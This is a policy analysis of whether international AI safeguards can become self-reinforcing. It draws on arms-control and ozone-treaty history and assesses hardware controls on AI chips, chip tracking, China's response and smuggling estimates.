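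Trade restrictions gave countries a stronger reason to join as membership grew. Members agreed to ban trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them, so each new member left non-members with fewer places to buy and sell. Brack reports that a non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members, so they penalized pollution rather than the refusal to sign. The negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the restrictions. Some had wanted to bring in as many countries as possible, while others had mainly wanted to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

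The second purpose helped make the threat believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that members had their own reason to carry out the trade ban, because it would keep production from shifting to countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks the threat alone was enough to change behaviour. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had no such penalty. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make extra cuts in the next period, but the limits for that period needed the country's consent, so it could bargain for a looser limit.

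Aid lowered the cost of joining. From 1990, richer members paid the compliance costs of poorer ones through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also had looser limits at first but had to reach the same end point. India initially refused to join and planned to expand its CFC production. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members offered to help pay for the transition.

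The treaty also changed what industry wanted. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising CFC substitutes, and compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%. These results are evidence against the common account that companies already had substitutes and the treaty required little they wouldn't have done anyway.

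Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, with a clear effect only from 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the signing, a possibility Dugoua also considered, patents should have jumped immediately. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the rise either, since patents increased similarly for substitutes that never appeared in consumer appliances. The companies had known of these molecules for decades but lacked the engineering knowledge to use them safely in thousands of products.

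Research of this kind should make later cuts cheaper, which makes tougher limits easier to accept. In the compliance condition, the treaty's operation lowered G. Dugoua measures the increase in research directly, but the last step, from research to tougher amendments, is inferred from the order of events and economic theory. The companies also gained a stake in enforcement because, as Barrett points out, the makers of CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty opened a market for the new products as it closed the old one.

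Some of the replacement chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, so members later had to negotiate limits on those too. In the 2010s, scientists measuring the atmosphere traced new emissions of one banned CFC largely to eastern China, which suggests that breaking the ban was still profitable for some producers after nearly everyone else had stopped making the chemical.

Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harmed every country and substitutes were fairly cheap. An AI agreement would lack some of these advantages. A refrigerator does the same job with a new coolant, but a state that gives up the most powerful AI may have no harmless substitute with the same military or economic advantage. The closest equivalent to a new coolant would be research that makes advanced AI safe to build, and nobody knows whether that would arrive as reliably.

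### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became stronger after a failure. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, which in practice concentrated on the nuclear material a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors had been visiting for years.

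The agency's governing board responded in 1992 by affirming that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states report many more activities, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Well over 100 states have since brought such agreements into force. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*.

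This is only partly a case of self-reinforcement, because a war exposed Iraq's programme after routine inspections had missed it. But the agency already had trained inspectors, a board that could act and a treaty that nearly every state had joined, so members could repair the system instead of starting again. Greif and Laitin expect that people will usually respond to an institution's failure by adjusting what they already have, because the familiar parts still help them predict one another's behaviour.

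Stronger inspections also gave states with something to hide a reason to leave. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea, which refused and announced it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal but left in 2003. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in 2021. The same reform can therefore make detection more likely in the states that stay while pushing out those that most need watching.

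To learn from a failure, people also have to survive it. Inspectors found Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb. People might also discover an AI safeguard's failure in time, for example if inspectors caught a secret training run, but the first serious failure could be the catastrophe that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

### Why inspection didn't save the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had eliminated nearly 2,700. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant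 in Utah.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified, although the ban on missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in 2019, and the treaty ended.

If the American accusation was correct, the United States found the missile even without inspectors on the ground. The main problem was therefore with the other two terms of the compliance condition, the penalty for cheating and the gain from it. The main penalty was that the other side might leave the treaty, but this threat had lost much of its force if Russia no longer valued the treaty. Meanwhile, the gain from having such missiles had grown for both countries. China, which had never joined, had built a large force of them, and American officials gave this as one reason for leaving.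 Russia had complained for years that its neighbours could have weapons that it could not.

Most of this decay was external, since the treaty didn't cause China's build-up, but the treaty's design contributed. It bound only two countries, so restraint put them at a greater disadvantage as others armed, and it had no working procedure for adding other countries. It also allowed its inspection system to lapse once the original missiles were gone. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, kept adding countries and chemicals to the agreement.

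### What arms control can teach AI inspectors

In April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at a workshop linked to Uppsala University studied 99 verification mechanisms from about 30 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, found that the number of parties largely determines who inspects. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, and an international body did the inspecting in the rest.

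International bodies also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating, though they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. This may be because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Using the same data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other. But all ten clauses that forbade interference with a rival's satellites and other national surveillance were in two-party treaties.

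These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties. They don't show which inspection systems caught more cheating, lasted longer or improved with age, so they can't be used to test Greif and Laitin's theory. Many of the mechanisms also come from the same few treaties, so 99 overstates the number of independent cases.

The two teams drew somewhat different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing AI laboratories under two-party arrangements and build an international inspectorate in the longer term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a treaty with many members would need a purpose-built inspectorate that continuously monitored signs such as electricity use and chip exports, and visited suspicious sites. They would have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a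 violator that has a powerful ally. The chance of detection would then not depend on diplomacy, though a powerful state could still refuse to admit inspectors.

The comparison with arms control works best for things inspectors can count or measure from outside, such as large data centres, and less well for what happens inside them. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a violation. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector would have to judge whether a system's abilities were dangerous.

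Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate could gain experience every year and still become worse at detecting violations if its methods fell behind.

Keeping that experience would also be difficult. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, so the best inspectors would get tempting offers from the firms they inspect. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years, which regularly forces out its most experienced people.

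## Can controls built into AI chips become too costly to remove?

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't easily tell what they are computing. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could help by making each chip record its own use or by preventing it from running without permission. Whether these controls would last depends on who wants to remove them. An owner would have to defeat the control in chips that already have it, whereas a manufacturer could leave it out of the next design and a government could stop requiring it. Tamper protection makes removal expensive for the owner, but manufacturers and governments would need other reasons to keep the control.

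### Location checks

The simplest control checks roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old reply.

The server also times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Signals in optical cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km.

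A fast reply from a chip shows that it is near the server, because added delay can only make it look farther away. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network could delay a chip in the next building. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Seoul is less than 400 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need a reply within about 2.5 milliseconds to show the same thing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that such checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

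If someone extracted the secret key, another device could pass the check in the missing chip's place. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of by a secret key, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Licences that expire

A licence can limit what a chip does as well as report on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design, proposed by the engineer James Petrie, in which the chip generates a random number and a licensing authority signs it, along with an allowance of computation. Circuits on the chip check the signature and count down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, they make the chip malfunction until it receives a new licence. Each chip would have thousands of these circuits, so defeating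 one would achieve little. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

A milder version, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. A data centre with 100,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this family of designs offline licensing and suggest that governments might use it if the risks grew or when dealing with less trusted parties.

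If a licensing authority closes, the chips it licenses stop or slow down, whereas closing an inspectorate ends inspections and leaves everyone free to cheat. Chip owners therefore have a reason to keep the authority running, but also to demand a permanent licence. The authority could grant one with a single signature, so the control might be very easy for it to remove even if owners would find it very hard to break.

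### Proofs of what a chip computed

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can produce a signed report of which program ran there. A developer could keep a model private and still use such a report to prove that the model had passed a safety test. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as better suited to tasks on single chips than to the hundreds or thousands of linked chips that train a leading model.

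Researchers have proposed checking training runs with a method called proof of learning. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result matches the next. If the developer had faked 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. In a run of 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat 3% of the work.

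This proves that a declared run happened as described, but it can't rule out a secret run on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors need to account for all the computation the chips could have done. If a data centre could have performed 100 units of computation in a month and verified records cover 97, at most 3 units could have gone to secret runs.

### The flexHEG design

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine these functions in one device. Its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can count operations, sign records and block whatever the rules forbid. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If the enclosure detects a break-in, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable itself by blowing microscopic fuses.

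Rival countries would have to trust the same device, even if each suspected the other of planting a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could review an existing design together, develop a new one jointly, or duplicate the critical parts. With duplication, each of two rival blocs would build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A bloc could not exploit a flaw hidden in its own processor, because the other processor would give a different output. Duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie think would be acceptable.

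The word "flexible" refers to the rules, which governments could update after the chips were sold. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring agreement from every government with a vote, or only from a supermajority. Requiring only a supermajority would make the rules easier to repair but also easier to abolish. Suppose seven governments decide independently, and each is 90% likely to approve an urgent security fix. The fix has a 48% chance of passing if all seven must agree, and a 97% chance if five are enough. If each government is 50% likely to support abolishing the rules, abolition has less than a 1% chance of passing under unanimity and a 23% chance if five votes are enough.

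Each update would also expire after a limited time, and the chips would then fall back on a baseline set of rules. If governments couldn't agree on a replacement, a strict baseline would preserve the safeguard through a long dispute, while a permissive one would let it lapse even if most governments wanted to keep it. Aarne and Petrie also discuss ratchets, rules that restrict how later rules can change. A ratchet that allowed limits to tighten but not loosen would make the safeguard more durable, but it would also preserve mistakes.

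### How soon they could be ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. Of those described here, only the simplest was close to use.

| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks through software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
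| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| FlexHEG records and claims | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Training runs that need several parties' approval | Speculative | A concept with no clear path to construction |

The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip controls and that wide deployment would take about 4 more. If work had begun when the paper appeared, wide deployment would come between late 2031 and spring 2034. A basic version could arrive sooner, because existing chips already have some of the parts. Nvidia's H100 can count its own operations and checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, comes from Nvidia. But these features, which Nvidia designed for cloud customers who share machines, don't protect the chip against someone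 who physically possesses it.

Location checks need less new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia could add them with a firmware update. Nvidia's trade association opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require such tracking, and has called the tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

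### What location checks would achieve

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It finds that location checks would give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they also have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

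In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's researchers, about how the team reached these conclusions. The team compared five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software, on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with these two methods, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

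Following up suspicious results would still require physical inspections. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent organisation run the servers. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's system includes inspections and central reporting, which may explain some of the difference in tone between the two.

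In the compliance condition, location checks raise p, the chance of being caught. They also lower G, the gain from cheating, because a smuggler has to pay to evade them. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. AI Frontiers argues reasonably that even an imperfect check gives a useful early warning, provided the government has enough investigators to follow up.

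### How quickly governed chips would outnumber the rest

A governed chip is one that carries a working control. If the world's total AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip from today is governed, the total will be eight times as large after three years. The share from ungoverned chips will have fallen from 100% to one-eighth, or 12.5%.

Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has measured it in three analyses. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a more recent annual increase of 2.6 times in computing capacity. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since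 2024. If new sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, so Li's figure is reasonable to use for now.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Ungoverned share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2.6 times (Li's recent figure) | 38% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 3.3 times (Emberson's average since 2022) | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

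The ungoverned chips' share falls quickly because the total grows, but most of those chips keep working. If 10% of them broke down each year, 73% would still work after three years. Better algorithms would also make them more useful. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, each surviving chip could do eight times as much after three years. The ungoverned chips would then make up about 4% of the world's computing power, but together they could do nearly six times as much as when the policy began.

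If a secret project is dangerous only when it can compete with the leading developers, its having a small share of the world's computing power is reassuring. But if it becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, the absolute amount of computing power matters more, and a falling share could be falsely reassuring. The monitoring that Aarne and Petrie propose for stockpiles of ungoverned chips would matter most in that second case.

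The calculation also assumes that every new chip is governed. Suppose instead that one-tenth of new computing power escapes the control. At Li's growth rate, the ungoverned total would be 2.7 times as large after three years, even if no chip broke down, and its share of all computing power could never fall below 10%. For comparison, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. Exempt products could cause a similar leak. Aarne and Petrie think that consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt, but O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming chips and linked them to train AI.

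Delay also lets more ungoverned computing power accumulate. If computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year while engineers developed the controls, the world would have about 4 times as much ungoverned computing power as it has now after 18 months, and about 46 times as much after four years. Growth may well slow before then, but a simple control introduced early could still be more useful than a much better one introduced late.

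### From a large share to a high cost of removal

The share of governed chips grows because people buy more chips, which they would do without the control, so this growth isn't in itself self-reinforcement. It is an outside trend that happens to help the safeguard, the opposite of external decay. Fast growth could just as easily work against the control. If every chip today were governed and governments then dropped the requirement, governed chips would fall to 5.7% of the total within three years at Li's growth rate. Having many governed chips in use therefore does little to keep a policy in place. Manufacturers and governments need another reason to want the control in the next generation of chips.

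Shared standards might make controls on AI chips harder to abandon. If all manufacturers used the same secure processor and report format, regulators could check every brand with the same tools, and a new manufacturer could copy a proven design. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would begin with an interim standard based on existing technology and replace it later. OpenTitan and Caliptra, open-source designs for security hardware that anyone can inspect, already provide some of what a standard would need, although such projects usually have limited funding. Commercial security features tend to be closely tied to one company's other products, which makes it hard to require competitors to copy them. No direct evidence yet shows that a shared standard would make governments or companies less willing to abandon the controls.

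The evidence is somewhat better for software that depends on the controls, because the underlying technology already has commercial uses. Cloud companies use trusted execution environments to protect customers' data. Intel has sold processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, which resembles an expiring licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between AI chips, which would let a regulator verify how many chips worked together and make it harder for thieves to steal a model during training. Disabling the encryption would remove the protection against theft as well as the oversight.

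Suppose a chip earns its owner $20,000 a year, a tenth of it from customers who require a signed security report. If removing the control also destroys the key that signs the reports, removal costs the owner $2,000 a year. If half of the income comes to depend on such reports, removal costs $10,000 a year. The control would be self-reinforcing if its own operation had led customers to expect the reports.

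This feedback would only work if the oversight and the security used the same keys, so that an owner couldn't remove one and keep the other. A manufacturer could separate them in a later design. The feedback would also restrain commercial owners much more than states, because a government running a secret project has no customers to lose.

International agreements could give manufacturers and governments their own reasons to keep the controls. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if regulators could reliably see where chips were and how they were being used, they might not need to forbid as many sales. Manufacturers would then keep the controls to keep their customers. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before lifting existing restrictions, and would probably still want other protections.

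The value of this incentive depends on how strict the alternative is. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that in early 2025 the United States extended some form of chip restriction to all but 18 countries. Under a policy that broad, a control that allowed more sales would have been worth a great deal to manufacturers. But the US government abandoned the policy within months, which removed much of that potential value. An agreement among several governments would be harder to reverse, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such international proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation.

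Simple controls might also make stricter ones cheaper to add. A regulator that tracked chips' locations would already have a register of them, secure ways to communicate with them and staff who understood them, all of which it could use to run a licensing system. This is plausible, since CSET's proposal would require much of that equipment and expertise, but nobody has tried it with AI chips. Companies and foreign governments could also resist even a basic location check because they would expect it to lead to stricter controls.

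### When one flaw affects every chip

A control on millions of chips is a valuable target. Suppose someone spends $50 million to find a flaw that anyone can then exploit through software for $10 a chip. Removing the control costs an average of $5,010 per chip if people exploit the flaw on 10,000 chips, but $60 if they exploit it on a million. The cost per chip falls as the control spreads, which is a form of self-erosion.

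If an attack requires someone to open each chip, at $5,000 in labour and equipment every time, tampering with a million chips would cost $5 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that even a state with specialised laboratories could not practically alter thousands of chips one at a time. A more serious danger is that a state might insert a weakness in a whole production run during design or manufacturing. A durable control therefore has to ensure that breaking one chip doesn't help much with the next, for example by giving each chip a unique key. It also needs careful supervision of the factories.

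Defenders benefit from scale as well. A $100 million security testing programme would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip if manufacturers made 10,000, but only $100 if they made a million. So the effect of growth on security depends partly on whether governments and manufacturers spend the savings on better protection. Aarne and Petrie point out that commercial chip designers usually rush to release products and may compromise on security testing, while buyers find it hard to judge how secure a chip is.

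The history of trusted execution environments isn't encouraging. Intel built one called SGX into many of its processors, and researchers repeatedly found new ways to defeat it after the processors went on sale. Attack methods tend to improve, so a chip that was secure against the best laboratory equipment when it was made may not be secure five years later.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but others are in the circuits themselves. If researchers find a serious weakness in an encryption method that a chip performs in fixed circuitry, the owner may have to replace the chip. Fixed circuitry prevents the owner from rewriting a safeguard, but also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. In Petrie's licensing design, for example, the information that each chip uses to check licences is fixed at manufacture so that nobody can substitute a false version. If the authority's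 secret signing key leaked, however, anyone who had it could issue licences that the chips would accept. A key that could be updated would solve this problem, but whoever controlled the updates could also remove the safeguard.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a more modest goal than an unbreakable chip. Tampering only needs to cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, while tampering by states needs to leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs that someone has moved or altered material. The hardware is therefore part of an inspection system, and the control would weaken if governments stopped paying for inspectors because they trusted the chips.

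A control can also undergo external decay, becoming less relevant even though it still works perfectly. Some proposals would limit the speed of connections between chips so that nobody could link enough of them to train an advanced model. But developers have found ways to train with about one-hundredth of the usual communication, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Limits on training computation face a similar problem, because a developer can train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit, or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training.

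Rapid growth in computing power would help the world recover from a flaw in the controls. If manufacturers corrected it in all new chips, the flawed ones would fall to 38% of total computing power after a year and 5.7% after three, at Li's growth rate. But the flaw could do a lot of harm in the meantime. Suppose every new chip uses the same design, and in the third year someone discovers how to disable its control. Governed chips would by then have nearly 17 times the computing power of all the ungoverned chips that existed when the policy began, and all that power would become ungoverned at once.

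If manufacturers used four separate designs in equal numbers, a flaw in one would release only about 4 times the original amount. This is a reason to avoid a single shared design, even though it would make the controls easiest to adopt. Manufacturers could agree on one format for reports and licences but use several independent designs for the security hardware. Software and agreements could then rely on the common format without every chip sharing the same weakness, although regulators would have several designs to test.

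## Do chip controls push buyers and rival states toward chips without them?

Chips with built-in controls will outnumber other chips only if people keep buying them. A buyer who fears that a foreign government could track or disable a chip may look for a supplier whose chips lack those functions. New customers give that supplier money and experience, which help it improve its chips and attract more buyers. The control is then self-eroding, because the reaction it provokes shrinks the share of the market it covers.

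Most of the evidence concerns export controls, the legal limits on who may buy advanced chips, which the United States has used since 2022 to keep the best ones out of China. A ban forces Chinese buyers to look elsewhere, whereas a control built into a chip still lets them buy it but makes it less attractive. Both can encourage China to rely on its own hardware. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that each added layer of monitoring gives China another reason to do so. The controls could then "compress the period of interdependence that gives those controls leverage".

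How strongly buyers react depends on what they would lose in a shutdown. Suppose a governed chip does $100 of work a year, and a rival's ungoverned chip does $60 of work for the same price. Every buyer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a foreign government will disable the governed chip. A company that would lose a year's work has an expected loss of $5, so the governed chip is still worth $95 to it. A government that relied on the chip in a crisis might lose $1,000. Its expected loss is $50, so the governed chip is worth only $50 to it, and it buys from the rival. If those purchases help the rival improve until its chips do $96 of work, and governed chips don't improve, companies will switch too, but they won't if both kinds improve at the same rate.

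Supporters of built-in controls reply that a dominant supplier can make them standard because its customers have no better alternative. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators would forbid fewer sales if they could see where chips were, so controls might also open markets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without location checks the US government has to choose between broad restrictions, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and freer exports, which smugglers exploit.

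### China's reaction to fears of tracking

US policymakers began to seriously discuss location tracking in chips in the spring of 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the White House was considering tracking too, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions.

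Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. It later developed software that can show which country some of its chips are in. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia says this software isn't a kill switch either, because the company can't use it to disable a chip. That might reassure a buyer worried about a shutdown, but it wouldn't reassure one worried about surveillance.

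Two weeks after the summons, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cited a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments. The trackers were separate from the chips, but they gave Chinese officials a concrete reason for suspicion. After the United States lifted its ban on H20 sales in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

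China is the clearest case of a buyer country moving away from chips after talk of putting controls in them, but this sequence doesn't prove that the talk caused the move. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and wanted its own chip industry to grow, so its security fears may have been sincere, a convenient justification, or both.

A second episode came in January 2026, when the United States began to license sales of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. Buyers had to disclose who would use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. This route was unlikely to reassure anyone who feared hidden switches. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30"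 rule, and warned companies against foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed another Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had still obtained around 10,000 each. As in the example of the $100 chip, the companies seem to want the hardware more than their government does.

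### How far China has replaced Nvidia

Nvidia's share of China's market for AI server chips fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers' share reached 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). These market shares don't show how much computing power the Chinese chips provide.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that this data centre in Inner Mongolia could do the work of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated the chips inside from Huawei's sales. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's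 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown of this chip that found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies. Much of Huawei's output so far has used foreign parts that the company stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. A site like Horinger therefore shows that China can replace Nvidia's finished chips, but it is weaker evidence that China can do without foreign suppliers.

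The newer Ascend 950 is stronger evidence of independence because Huawei relies much more on a Chinese factory to make it, and one version probably uses Chinese memory. Chinese chips have also started running popular models for users, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, but running a finished model is easier than training one.

Chinese chips may be starting to power training runs too, as Hugging Face says they are. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

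Quantity is a much bigger obstacle. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

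The main limit on Huawei's AI chip output is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Because Huawei lacks memory rather than customers, buyers fleeing American controls wouldn't help it make many more chips this year, so one step in the self-erosion argument fails for now. Those buyers could still finance new factories and software that help Huawei later.

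US controls on memory and chipmaking machines help keep that bottleneck in place, but they also encourage China to develop substitutes. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips will get more computing out of each gigabyte, which offsets much of China's gain.

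Selling China more chips to slow this process would also increase its AI computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huawei's share is small, but its output for 2026 would still fill about eleven sites the size of Horinger, and no control designed in the United States would cover any of them.

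### What smuggling shows about demand

Chinese buyers pay extra for illegal American chips, which suggests that they don't generally prefer domestic ones. The most widely quoted estimate is that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites it as one of several estimates, and it matches the central estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90% range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Because many of the chips were recent models, the central estimate equals the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

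Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

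The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators have found. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10%, which would make the true total ten times the known amount, to 80%, which would make it 1.25 times the known amount.

Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 for the two years. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

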